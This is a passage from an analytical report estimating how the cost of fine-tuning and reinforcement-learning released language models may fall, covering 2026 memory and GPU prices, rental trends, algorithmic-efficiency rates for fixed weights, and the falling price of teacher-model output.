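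Forecasts differ on how long this will last. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who expect supply from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30% to 50% for two or three more quarters. TrendForce's November forecast, reported in EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026), is that prices will keep rising through 2027, but more slowly each quarter. Compounding its forecast ranges gives memory prices 8% to 31% higher at the end of 2027 than at the end of 2026.

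*Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that TrendForce expects memory prices to fall in 2028, when new factories open. In a scenario that is worse for the industry, with tighter export controls and fewer orders from cloud companies, TrendForce expects prices to fall from the last quarter of 2027. The manufacturers themselves predict shortages until 2029 or 2030. They profit when customers believe this and sign contracts early, and the chairman of the computer maker Acer has accused them of exaggerating for that reason, but they also know their own order books better than anyone else.

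### Why memory decides what an individual can train at home

A slow GPU makes training take longer, but one with too little memory may not be able to train the model at all, or may do so only very slowly, by constantly fetching parts of it from elsewhere.

Qwen3-32B, the model in Job A, has 32 billion weights, which fill 64 GB at the usual two bytes each. The largest gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, has 32 GB of memory. Training all the weights by the standard method takes 256 GB, because it stores four numbers per weight: the weight itself, the direction in which to adjust it, and two running averages of past adjustments. Eight RTX 5090s would hold exactly that much, with no room for the data that passes through the network, and would cost about $52,000 at late-November prices. Home users therefore depend on methods that need much less memory, such as training only an adapter and storing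 the weights with fewer digits.

Mixture-of-experts models such as GLM-4.5-Air, the base for Job B, make the problem worse. They need little computing for their size, but the GPUs still have to store every weight, and GLM-4.5-Air's weights take up 212 GB.

Consumer cards have also become very expensive. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026), which tracks the cheapest card in stock in each of ten countries, found a 35% rise in three months. Its data put the RTX 5090 at $9,400 in the US in October, against a launch price of $1,999, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia RTX 5080 Super rumor suggests it's now delayed* (2026). Chinese companies added to the demand by buying more than a million of Nvidia's gaming and workstation cards in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. RTX 5090 prices have since fallen somewhat.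 In Germany, Hardwareluxx's *GeForce RTX 5090* (2026) found cuts of 10% to 19% from the peak on 30 November. But the price of the average card still rose 6% that month, according to TecnoAndroid's *RTX 5090 in calo* (2026).

The table shows US sale prices from TechRadar's *Black Friday 2026 graphics card deals* (2026), with the price per gigabyte worked out from them.

| Card | Memory | Price, late November 2026 | Price per GB |
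|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | $6,500 | $203 |
| RTX 5080 | 16 GB | $2,250 | $141 |
| RTX 5060 Ti | 16 GB | $830 | $52 |
| RTX 3060 | 12 GB | $414 | $34 |

Two RTX 5060 Ti cards have as much memory as one RTX 5090 for about a quarter of the price, though they are slower and have to pass data between them. Renting is usually the better choice. Sarı gives a median rent of $0.72 an hour for an RTX 5090, so the card's current price would cover about 9,000 hours of rent, a little over a year of continuous use, and a buyer would also have to pay for electricity. The launch price would have covered less than four months.

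### Annual factors for three and five years

We need to project $c$, the price per operation of renting GPUs. The annual factor is the number by which that price is divided each year.

| Case | Annual factor | Price falls after three years by | After five years by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1.1x | 1.3x | 1.6x |
| Middle | 1.3x | 2.2x | 3.7x |
| Fast | 1.5x | 3.4x | 7.6x |

In the slow case, computing gets cheaper at roughly the pace seen by someone who kept renting H100s. Between the first half of 2023 and April 2026, the contract rent fell from about $3.05 to $2.40, or by a factor of 1.08 a year. The purchase price of the H100 and the amount of memory a dollar buys improved at about the same pace. This would continue only if shortages kept coming back or the present one lasted as long as the memory makers say. Prices could also rise over a whole three-year period, but that seems unlikely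 with new memory factories due by 2028.

The middle case is close to the 33% a year in Epoch AI's earlier study, which covers 15 years and so averages over several booms and gluts. It is also close to the pace at which H100 rents fell before October 2025. If rents stay flat for a year and a half after a release in late 2026 and then fall 1.5x a year, they fall by an average of about 1.2x a year over three years and 1.3x a year over five. In that scenario, the middle case is slightly too fast for three years and about right for five.

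The fast case uses Epoch AI's estimate of 49% a year. Renters would get that rate only if rental firms competed again and passed on the gains of each new chip generation, and if memory became cheap enough for training to use the extra speed. The top of Epoch AI's interval, 66% a year, would give a factor of 12.6 after five years, but that is hard to believe for training jobs when memory improves as slowly as Del Sozzo and colleagues found.

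The date of release matters nearly as much as the trend. A job on H100s cost about 40% more in April 2026 than in October 2025. B300 rents in late 2026 are close to their peak, and a return to the rent of a year earlier would by itself cut the cost of a job by a factor of 1.6. A three-year projection can easily be off by that much in either direction.

For training at home, the slow growth in memory per dollar is the better guide, even if rents fall quickly. Memory per dollar grew about 9% a year at launch prices, so after five years the same money would buy about one and a half times as much memory, though cards currently sell far above their launch prices.

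## How much cheaper do training methods get when the model itself is fixed?

Better training methods make an improvement cheaper by reaching the same result with less computing. Published estimates of how much less range from about 3x to 60x a year, but they describe developers who train new models and can change anything about them. Someone improving a released model has to keep its design and start from its weights, which rules out many of the largest gains. A reasonable guess for them is 1.5x a year, though it could be as low as 1.1x or as high as 2x.

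### Where the published rates come from

The usual reference is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers only pre-training. It estimates that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7x reduction per year, usually rounded to 3x, with an interval of 1.8x to 6.3x.

A later estimate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale, and assumed that a model's capability $C_m$ depends on its training compute $F_m$ like this:

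$$C_m = k \log F_m + b$$

Here $k$ is how much capability extra compute adds, and $b$ is the quality of the methods. The estimate of $k$ comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a generation share the same data and methods but differ in how much compute they used. The growth rate of $b$ comes from the most capable models. With $k = 0.168$ and $b$ rising by 0.297 a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$ a year. The result depends heavily on $k$. Llama 2 alone gives 4x a year and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20x, and the full range runs from 1x, which would mean no progress, to 50x.

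The highest figure comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) asks how quickly other developers can reach a capability with less compute once somebody has reached it. This is closer to the access effect than progress at the frontier is. The method has four steps:

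1. Take each model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten common tests, and Epoch AI's estimate of its training compute.
2. For each of a series of scores (5, 10, 15 and so on), list the models that reached that score with less compute than any model before them.
3. Draw the best-fitting line through those models on a chart of compute against release date. Its slope is the annual rate for that score.
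4. Combine the slopes into one rate.

The median slope is 16x a year. A weighted average, using weights the author chose by judgement, is 57x, rounded up to 60x in the title. The author doesn't fully believe either number and, after considering other research, expects 20x for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

One commenter on the full post noted that its detailed results range from 1.15x to about 19,400x a year, which suggests that the method is unreliable. The commenter also suspected that two models trained with unusually large amounts of compute, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, drove the result. When the author reran the analysis without them, the median stayed at 16x and the average fell to 44x, and the commenter withdrew that claim. Grok 3 still shows how the method can go wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out about a week later and scored in the same range with far less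 estimated compute, but that difference did not come from a tenfold algorithmic discovery made that week.

Another objection is that later models do better on tests partly because their developers tuned them to those tests, or because the questions leaked into their training data. The index also includes tests of using tools, which hardly anyone trained for in 2023. And many recent models "reason" at length before answering, so part of the saving in training is offset by a higher cost of use. The author thinks this extra cost matters little because the cost per task is small, while the commenter thinks it matters for the economically useful tasks that models can only just do. Even so, their forecasts ended up close. Starting from a DeepSeek model of September 2025, the author expected the compute needed to match its score to fall 20-fold in a year, and the commenter expected about 13-fold.

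Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these and other estimates and gives a best guess of 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. It warns that none of the estimates fully captures progress in post-training, because developers publish too little about how much compute they use for it. This is a serious gap here, since post-training is most of what people do to a released model.

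### What the developer settles before release

The rates measure how fast the compute needed to build a model of a given quality falls. Much of that saving comes from decisions made before training starts. Epoch AI cites OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The gap implies progress of 2x to 5x a year. None of that progress reduces the compute needed to improve GPT-3 itself, because gpt-oss-20b has a different design and was trained on different text.

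Two changes may account for most of the gains in pre-training efficiency between 2017 and 2023, according to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). The first was the switch from the LSTM, an older network design, to the Transformer, which nearly all language models now use. The second was the "Chinchilla" correction of 2022, when developers learned that they had been training oversized models on too little text. Both changes matter more at larger scale. In the paper's experiments, a modern Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an LSTM at $10^{15}$ FLOP, and 26 times less at $3 \times 10^{16}$. If the same trend continued to $10^{23}$ FLOP, the Transformer would need more than 20,000 times less compute.

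That last number extrapolates at least five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments, so it deserves little weight. The general point is more solid. The compute behind notable models grew about 4.1x a year, so part of what looks like steady progress from new ideas may be two old ideas producing larger gains at larger scale. Anyone who downloads a recent model already has both and can't gain anything more from them.

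Better data is the other large source of progress, and Epoch AI suspects that it accounts for most of the gains. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency improved 10x a year, DeepSeek-V3's methods would have to be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's, which Epoch AI finds hard to believe from the differences in design alone. Developers choose the pre-training data before release, so someone who starts from finished weights can benefit from better text only by continuing the pre-training, as Cursor did in Job C.

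*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* compares two Alibaba models, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The Qwen3 model came out about seven and a half months later, used roughly a tenth of the training compute and scored higher. Before post-training, the two models scored about the same, although on a different set of tests. This suggests that the new design and data saved the compute, while newer post-training, which taught the model to reason before answering, made it more capable. The owner of the older model can't recover the compute used to train it, but can apply similar post-training to it.

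The table sorts the sources of progress by whether they work on a model that somebody else has already trained.

| Source of progress | Does it work on released weights? |
|---|---|
| New network designs, including mixture-of-experts | No, because the weights only work in the design they were trained for |
| Better balance between model size and amount of text | No |
| Better pre-training data | Only if the trainer continues the pre-training |
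| Adapters, quantisation and offloading | Yes, but most trainers already use them |
| Better optimisers (rules for adjusting the weights) and faster code | Yes, up to a limit |
| Better choice of fine-tuning examples | Yes |
| More efficient reinforcement learning | Yes, at an unknown rate |

### Methods that mainly save memory

LoRA, the adapter method from Job A's kind of fine-tuning, replaces a large adjustment with two small ones. Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a table of weights $W_0$. Full fine-tuning can change every entry in the table. LoRA leaves $W_0$ alone and adds the product of two narrow tables, $B$ and $A$:

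$$W = W_0 + BA$$

The rank is the number of columns in $B$, which equals the number of rows in $A$. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, $W_0$ has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 8, $A$ and $B$ together have about 65,500, or 0.4% as many.

The saving in computing is much smaller, as *LoRA Is Slower Than You Think* (2025) explains. In full fine-tuning, each layer does three large calculations for every batch of examples. It computes its output, passes the error back to the previous layer, and works out how to change its own weights. LoRA shrinks only the third, so the computation per layer falls from about three units to a little over two. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing research by the company Thinking Machines Lab, likewise reports that LoRA can match full fine-tuning with about 67% of the compute.

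In practice a trainer may save less. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) trained Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, to the same level of skill with full fine-tuning, LoRA at rank 8 and LoRA at rank 64. Rank 8 needed 95% of the compute of full fine-tuning, and rank 64 needed 85%. Each LoRA step took less compute than a full fine-tuning step, but rank 8 needed 1.56 times as many steps. Each method had only one run, so these ratios are rough.

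LoRA saves far more memory, because the trainer no longer needs to store the adjustments and running averages for every weight. *ChronoLLM* (2025), which trained models to write code for physics simulations, reports that a version of Llama with 70 billion weights usually needs more than eight H100s for full fine-tuning but only about four with LoRA. At eight bytes per weight, full fine-tuning takes 560 GB of the 640 GB on eight H100s, which leaves little room for the data. In *SRPO* (2026), which describes a method for training models to solve long problems, LoRA used about a third of the memory of full fine-tuning and reached 97.8% of its score on a mathematics competition. The competition has only 30 questions, so the gap was about half a question.

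Whether an adapter can learn as much as the full model depends on how much there is to learn. Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, compared the two on about 100,000 question-and-answer pairs and about 20 billion tokens of raw text. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* describes a consensus that LoRA falls behind on very large datasets like the second, which exceed what an adapter can store, and argues that an adapter has enough capacity for typical post-training datasets. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) reviews research on RL and reports that LoRA performs about as well as full training, even at very low rank, possibly because RL adds only a small amount of information to the model.

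LoRA also takes more trial and error. *ChronoLLM* calls its LoRA results comparable to those of full fine-tuning, but the LoRA version of its 70-billion-weight model scored below the model it started from on three measures. Failed attempts like this can easily use up a one-third saving in compute.

Quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits, also saves memory. Chan and colleagues cite a method that let people run models two to three times larger than they could with the usual 16-bit numbers on the same hardware. Combining quantisation with LoRA saves far more. Full fine-tuning of Qwen3-32B takes 256 GB of memory. If the trainer stores the original weights in four bits each and trains only an adapter, the weights take up 16 GB and the adapter adds a little more. The job then fits on one RTX 5090, which rents for about a quarter of the price of an H100 but is slower.

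Offloading keeps most of the model in the computer's ordinary memory and copies each layer to the GPU only when the calculation reaches it. The model still takes up the same total memory, but most of it is the cheaper kind. Even in four bits, GLM-4.5-Air's 106 billion weights take up 53 GB, too much for any gaming card, so offloading is the obvious way to train it on one. The GPU still does just as many operations, though, and spends much of its time waiting for data. The rise in DRAM prices in 2026 has also made the saving from using ordinary memory much smaller.

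Chan and colleagues mention a simpler option, dropping the two running averages that the standard optimiser keeps for each weight. This halves the memory needed for full fine-tuning, but finding a suitable step size then takes time and compute.

The starting cost already includes all these methods, so only improvements to them would count as savings, and there is little room for those. Going from four bits per weight to one would cut memory by at most another factor of four. LoRA already skips most of the third calculation, so further work on adapters can hardly reduce the cost per step.

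### Faster code and better optimisers

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay by a self-described non-expert, argues that speedups from better training code can't keep compounding, because a GPU can't be busy more than 100% of the time. The code for a new setup may be 20 times slower than it could be in its first, careless version, and still three times slower many months later. The essay also warns against counting the same gain twice. If a new chip handles shorter numbers faster and engineers adapt their code to use them, the price trend for chips may already include the saving.

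The best evidence of how such savings accumulate comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed accuracy on eight H100s as fast as possible. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, classified all 77 records that 36 contributors set between May 2024 and March 2026. Training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. Shallow and moderate ideas, such as switching to a newer software library, account for about 21x of this. Ideas taken directly from other people's work contributed 6.7x, adapted ideas 3.0x and new inventions 1.6x.

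Over those 22 months the time fell by about 6.5x a year, but this rate reflects catching up more than new progress. Most of the first 20 records came from adopting techniques that leading developers already used. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* treats the contest as a stand-in for all progress since GPT-2 in 2019, which spreads the same 30-fold gain over seven years and gives about 1.6x a year. The contest holds the data and the approximate size of the model constant, so it is closer to fixed weights than any of the estimates above. But contestants can redesign the network, and the analysis found that these changes cut the time most.

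In that analysis, almost all of the speedup came from needing fewer operations. Everything else, including faster code, added only about 1.1x over the whole contest, because the starting code was already well optimised. Faster code would probably add little to a mature recipe for supervised fine-tuning for the same reason.

Optimisers carry over to an existing model more easily than network designs. A contestant in the speedrun invented one called Muon, and the developers of GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2 later used it to train models thousands of times larger than the speedrun's. Someone who continues pre-training a released model can switch to a new optimiser, because doing so doesn't require starting from scratch. It is less clear how much a new optimiser would help in a short fine-tuning run on a small adapter.

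### Better examples and more efficient reinforcement learning

Some of the cheapest ways to save on fine-tuning involve finding and removing unnecessary parts of the recipe, as Shen and colleagues did in Job A when they dropped the tests. This kind of finding can apply to any released model, and it costs the next trainer nothing to use. Stronger teachers can also improve the examples, but that saving counts toward the price of teachers.

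Data has also been important in pre-training. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* reports that the original GPT-2 XL probably trained on about 100 billion tokens, and that a later reproduction matched it on one test with fewer than 30 billion, mostly because it used a collection of educational web pages and read each page only once. The essay estimates that the quality of the text alone, with the amount held fixed, is worth perhaps 2x to 4x. The test may also favour educational text.

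RL has the most room for savings, because it is expensive and new. In INTELLECT-3, three-quarters of the GPUs only generated attempts, and the rest used those attempts to adjust the weights. This split decides what each saving is worth:

- LoRA saves up to a third of the computing on the training side. Since that side uses only a quarter of the GPUs, the saving is about 8% of the total.
- Doubling the speed at which the model produces attempts would cut the total by 37.5%, which makes the job 1.6 times cheaper.
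- Halving the number of attempts needed would halve the cost of both sides.

Faster generation comes from serving software, which can use techniques such as speculative decoding, where a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large one checks them all at once. These savings grow much more slowly than the falling price of AI services might suggest. *The Price of Progress* estimated that, among open models, better methods cut the price of a given quality of answer by about 3x a year, after allowing for cheaper chips. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of that drop to small models distilled from larger ones. Someone running RL on a released model can't switch to a smaller one, because the attempts have to come from the model being trained.

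Needing fewer attempts would help more. *SRPO* has the model list what went wrong in an attempt before it tries again, then trains the model on what it learned this way. The model scored 73.3% on the mathematics competition with these notes and 65.8% when it tried again without them, a difference of about two questions out of 30. The comparison doesn't measure how much compute the notes save, but it does show that trainers are still finding ways to help models learn more from each attempt.

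Chips also sit idle for much of the time in RL. If engineers made RL use chips as fully as ordinary training does, its cost would fall by about half, going by the utilisation ranges in Denain and Wu's main text. This would be a one-time saving.

### Fixed targets: ImageNet, GPT-3 and GPT-2

The longest histories of falling training costs track the cost of reaching a fixed target while everything else changes. They show how far that cost can fall in total, and with some work one can separate out the savings that carry over to a fixed model.

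The cost of training the ImageNet classifier fell at least 200-fold between 2017 and 2021, or 3.8x a year. Two trends that Pilz and colleagues cite account for most of the drop. GPU price-performance doubled about every two years, a 4x gain over the period, and the compute needed to reach the same accuracy halved every nine months, a gain of about 40x, for a combined 160x. From 2012 to 2019, the compute needed to match AlexNet, a famous early image classifier, fell by 97.7%, or about 1.7x a year. Much of the gain in both cases came from new network designs.

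The computing for GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later Mosaic, which sold training services and so had a commercial interest in the claim, said it could reach the same performance for a tenth of the price. If so, the cost fell 3.2x a year, of which cheaper hardware would explain about 1.4x.

GPT-2 has the best-documented history. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who estimates that OpenAI paid about $43,000 to train it in 2019. In January 2026, Karpathy's program nanochat trained a model that scored slightly higher on a combination of 22 tests. Training took 3.04 hours on eight H100s and cost about $73. The cost had fallen about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5x a year. A week later, the training time on nanochat's public leaderboard was down to 2.76 hours.

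*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests how the 600x might break down:

| Source | Share of the fall | Annual factor over seven years | Available for fixed weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6x | 1.3x | Yes, but it belongs to the price of computing |
| Better network design and optimisers | 5x | 1.3x | Only the optimisers |
| Faster code | 2.5x | 1.1x | Yes |
| Better data | 8x | 1.3x | Only through fine-tuning or continued pre-training |

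The essay offers this split as a rough check of its argument and doesn't measure any of the parts. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* found a similar split for an earlier stage of the same history, from 2019 to 2024, with about 10x from hardware, 3x from needing fewer operations (mainly through better use of data), and a little over 2x from everything else. The hardware figures differ because one uses a long-run trend and the other compares actual rental prices. The 2019 costs are also uncertain by a large factor.

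None of these histories starts from old weights. Karpathy's program trains a new network with a modern design and would get the same result if OpenAI had never released GPT-2. Three cases from 2025 and 2026 do involve the same weights or the same size of model, but none shows clearly how much cheaper the methods became. Shen and colleagues matched an earlier RL project at about a 26th of its cost by training on a teacher's examples instead of using RL, so most of the saving depends on the teacher. INTELLECT-3 beat Z.AI's own finished version of the same base model, but we can't calculate a rate without knowing what Z.AI spent on post-training. Cursor's Composer 2.5 improved on Composer 2, which was built from the same base, but used nearly twice as much compute.

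A direct test would train one old model, such as Llama 2 from 2023, to the same score twice, once with 2023 methods and once with today's. Using the same chips both times would exclude the effect of better hardware, and using the same teacher model, or none, would exclude the effect of better teachers. The ratio of GPU-hours would then be the gain from better methods alone.

### Annual factors for the fixed-weights gain

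Until somebody runs such a test, the GPT-2 history is the best evidence of the rate. The annual factor below is how many times fewer GPU-hours a given improvement takes each year on the same chips, so it reflects both fewer operations and less idle time.

| Case | Annual factor | GPU-hours fall after three years by | After five years by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1.1x | 1.3x | 1.6x |
| Middle | 1.5x | 3.4x | 7.6x |
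| Fast | 2x | 8x | 32x |

The slow case assumes that only faster code carries over. In the GPT-2 history, faster code accounted for a 2.5x gain over seven years, or 1.14x a year. This case fits Job A best, because supervised fine-tuning with an adapter is a mature recipe and most of the improvement in its data will come from better teachers, which is already counted in the cost of teacher output.

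In the middle case, trainers also get better at choosing what to train on, and fine-tuning data improves as quickly as pre-training data did. Faster code and better data together gave a 20x improvement in seven years, or 1.5x a year. This assumption is generous for data, because replacing all of a model's training text changes more than adding a little at the end, but it leaves out improvements in RL. Closing the gap in how fully RL uses its chips over three years would alone give about 1.26x a year, so 1.5x seems about right for Jobs B and C.

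The fast case requires RL to go through something like the speedrun. Suppose RL costs fall 6.5x in one year, as trainers adopt each other's best ideas, and then 1.3x a year, roughly the rate that *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates for improvements to the core training method. The average would be 2.2x a year over three years and 1.8x over five. All the software gains in the GPT-2 history, including new network designs, together cut costs 1.9x a year. A fixed model could match that only if RL improves much faster than pre-training did.

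The published rates of 6x to 60x a year are too high even for the fast case because they include gains from new model designs, new pre-training data and distillation from stronger models. Someone improving a fixed model can't use the new designs, can use only part of the new data, and has to pay separately for distillation. The published rates are a better guide to how soon a newer open model will offer the same ability for free.

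## How much do cheaper and better teacher models save?

The price of teacher output of a given quality falls perhaps threefold each year, faster than cheaper rented computing or better training methods reduce costs. This saves only a modest amount of money, because teacher output is a small part of most projects' costs. A stronger teacher saves far more when it lets the trainer copy an ability that would otherwise require reinforcement learning.

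### How a teacher's answers become training data

The trainer collects questions or tasks from the field where the student should improve. A script sends each one to the teacher, usually with an instruction to write out the steps, and saves the answer. If a program can check the answers, the trainer throws away the wrong ones. The student then trains on the rest. At each point in a saved answer, it predicts the next token, and the training procedure adjusts its weights to make the teacher's choice more likely.

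The teacher's part of the bill, $Mq$, depends on four numbers:

$$M q = \frac{n L}{r}\, q$$

Here $n$ is the number of usable examples the student needs, $L$ is the length of an answer in tokens, $r$ is the share of answers that pass the check, and $q$ is the price per token. Suppose the trainer needs 10,000 solutions of 10,000 tokens each and all of them pass the check. That is 100 million tokens, which cost $1,000 at $10 per million and $50 at $0.50 per million. If only half the answers pass, both costs double.

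Prices in 2026 cover this whole range and more. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) lists $30 per million output tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and $6 for GPT-5.6 Luna, a budget model that came out eleven weeks later. Generating the 100 million tokens would cost $3,000 with GPT-5.5, $600 with Luna and $110 with GLM-4.5-Air, one of the teachers in Job A.

A budget model can replace a flagship as a teacher in some subjects but not others. OpenAI reported 23 test results for both GPT-5.5 and the cheaper Luna, and Luna scored higher on 9, including 7 of the 10 that cover agentic and professional work. But on a test of recalling details from very long texts, Luna scored 41.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.5%. The cheaper teacher would probably be good enough for training a coding agent, but not for training a model to read long legal files.

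A better teacher makes fewer mistakes, which raises $r$, and may write more instructive answers, which lowers $n$. In Job A, each doubling of the number of examples raised the score by about 2.4 points, both between 400 and 7,400 examples and between 7,400 and 16,000. If a better teacher made each example as useful as two of the old ones, the trainer could reach the same score with half as many, or gain about 2.4 points for the same money.

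A better teacher matters more for how good the student can get. Job A's students could barely outperform their teachers, so only a stronger teacher can improve them past that point.

### Why estimates of the price fall run from 1.4x to 900x a year

The highest figures come from Epoch AI. It tracked the lowest price per token among models that reached a given milestone, such as GPT-4's score on a particular test. Across six tests and three years, the price fell between 9x and 900x a year. The price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, fell 40x a year. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, and Microsoft's Phi 4 beat its score for $0.12 in December 2024. The fastest falls were the most recent, and Epoch AI doubts they will last.

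*The Price of Progress*, from the FutureTech group at MIT, corrects for two things that this method leaves out. One is that newer models often write much longer answers, so a low price per token can hide a high price per question. The researchers therefore collected old prices from archived web pages, covering April 2024 to November 2025, and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model had used on the test. They then fitted this equation to the models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price:

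$$\log(\text{price of running the test}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log\frac{\text{score}}{1-\text{score}} + \beta_2 t$$

The coefficient $\beta_2$ gives the yearly change in price at a constant score. The price fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7 a year on a test of competition mathematics. On SWE-bench Verified it fell by a factor of 4.7 a year, but that estimate comes from 13 data points, and its 90% interval ranges from a rise in price to a 32-fold drop.

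The other correction is for competition. A closed model's price can fall because its owner accepts a smaller profit, which can't go on for long. Anyone can host an open-weight model, so hosts have little room to charge much more than their costs. Among open models, prices fell 4.6x a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7x a year in mathematics. Shrinking profits may therefore explain much of the faster fall in mathematics and very little of the fall in science. Part of the fall among open models comes from cheaper chips, and without that effect the rate is about 3x a year. With GPU rents rising in 2026, buyers may see something closer to 3x for now.

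A trainer gets these savings only by switching to the most efficient model each time. When the researchers included every open model, not just the record-setters, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2x a year, and the uncertainty interval includes no fall.

In an earlier analysis, the same team, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, estimated that prices for open models fell 3x to 12x a year, depending on the method. Prices for input tokens, the text a model reads, fell almost twice as fast as prices for output tokens, the text it writes. The lowest estimate, about 3x a year, is for output prices, so it best fits a trainer who buys long written solutions. Job A's teacher bill should follow input prices more closely, because almost all of its billed tokens are text that the teacher rereads with each request.

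### Why a cheap correct answer is not a cheap example

*The plunging price of thought*, an Epoch AI report by Roodman and Luke Emberson (2026), tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests in mathematics, science and games. Since 2023 that cost has fallen about 47% a quarter, or 13x a year. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, the cost falls about 66% a quarter (about 75x a year) just after a score is first reached, and 32% a quarter (about 4.7x a year) after two years. The later rate is almost the same as the one for open models in *The Price of Progress*.

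If the quarterly rate slowed steadily over the first two years and then stayed constant, the average would be about 12x a year over three years and 8x a year over five. Roodman and Emberson suggest that new abilities carry a scarcity premium, which competition and better engineering then reduce. They think "benchmark-maxxing", or tuning models for popular tests, can't explain the whole fall. It still matters when choosing a teacher, because a model tuned to match a stronger one on a test may write worse solutions to other problems.

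*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) illustrates the trend with OpenAI's o3, which scored 75% on GPQA Diamond in January 2025 for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, Luna scored about the same for $0.0004 a question. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) puts the drop at roughly 725-fold.

The example is less useful to someone buying training data. At Luna's list price of $6 per million output tokens, $0.0004 buys fewer than 70 tokens, even if reading the question were free. An answer that short can't contain much of the reasoning the student is supposed to learn. A worked solution of 10,000 tokens from Luna costs six cents, 150 times as much as the bare answer.

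### When tokens get cheaper and tasks don't

The price of an answer is its length times the price per token. If tokens get 4 times cheaper while answers get 10 times longer, each answer costs 2.5 times as much. Something like this has happened with the best models. *The Price of Progress* estimates that running the strongest model available became 3x to 18x more expensive each year, although the price of reaching any given score fell. Epoch AI explains that RL lets models solve harder tasks largely by producing longer outputs, and that harder tasks often need more steps anyway.

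A trainer who repeats the same job three years after release can ask for answers of the same length, so only the price per token matters. Using the latest reasoning model as the teacher means paying for longer answers and for more training compute, which grows with the number of tokens.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), an Oxford study, combined 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale built from 4,605 test scores to estimate how the price per token changed at a constant level of capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, that price fell about 40% a year, or 1.7x, with estimates from 1.4x to 2.4x depending on how the price index was built. The price of any one model barely changed. Almost all of the fall came when new and better models arrived at prices similar to those of older models. Half of the fall came in two months, and the price did not fall from January to July 2026.

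Zhu's rate is much lower than the others partly because it averages over all the models on sale, while a trainer can pick the cheapest one that is good enough. But even the price of the cheapest listing above a fixed level of capability fell only 1.6x to 2.3x a year, depending on the level. The period Zhu covers also starts in 2025, after most of the price falls in Epoch AI's milestones. The capability scale is another weak point, because six of the ten tests that link older models to newer ones show signs that answers leaked into training data. Leaving those six out cuts the fastest estimate from 2.4x a year to about 1.5x.

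Zhu's first version, from August 2026, reported that the price of a completed task had stopped falling because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. The November revision withdraws that result. The study has only one measurement of each model's token use, from July or August 2026, and had to apply it to every earlier month. The revised estimates range from a 2.2x yearly rise to a 1.6x yearly fall, and none is clearly different from no change. They also cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Roodman and Emberson's data, so they can't confirm or refute the 13x rate.

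List prices leave out discounts and changes in what customers choose. Data from Ramp, a company that handles business spending, show that the average price American firms paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March 2026 to $0.68 in September (Fortune, 2026). This was partly because firms moved to cheaper models, as frontier models' share of usage fell from about 53% in early August to 45% in September. The average therefore doesn't measure the price of a fixed level of quality, but a trainer whose task doesn't need the best teacher can also save money by choosing a cheaper one.

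Most companies that sell closed models forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs, so developers usually use open-weight teachers instead. *The Price of Progress* found that open-weight models offer the best value at low and middle prices, and closed models at the highest prices.

### What a student can't learn by copying

A model's size limits how much knowledge it can hold, but Epoch AI's data suggest that the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 was far below that limit. It scored 45.3% on the MMLU knowledge test, and Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, scored 71.0% a year later. However, Meta trained Llama 3.1 from scratch on different text, so fine-tuning Llama 2 on a teacher's answers might recover only part of the gap, especially with a small adapter.

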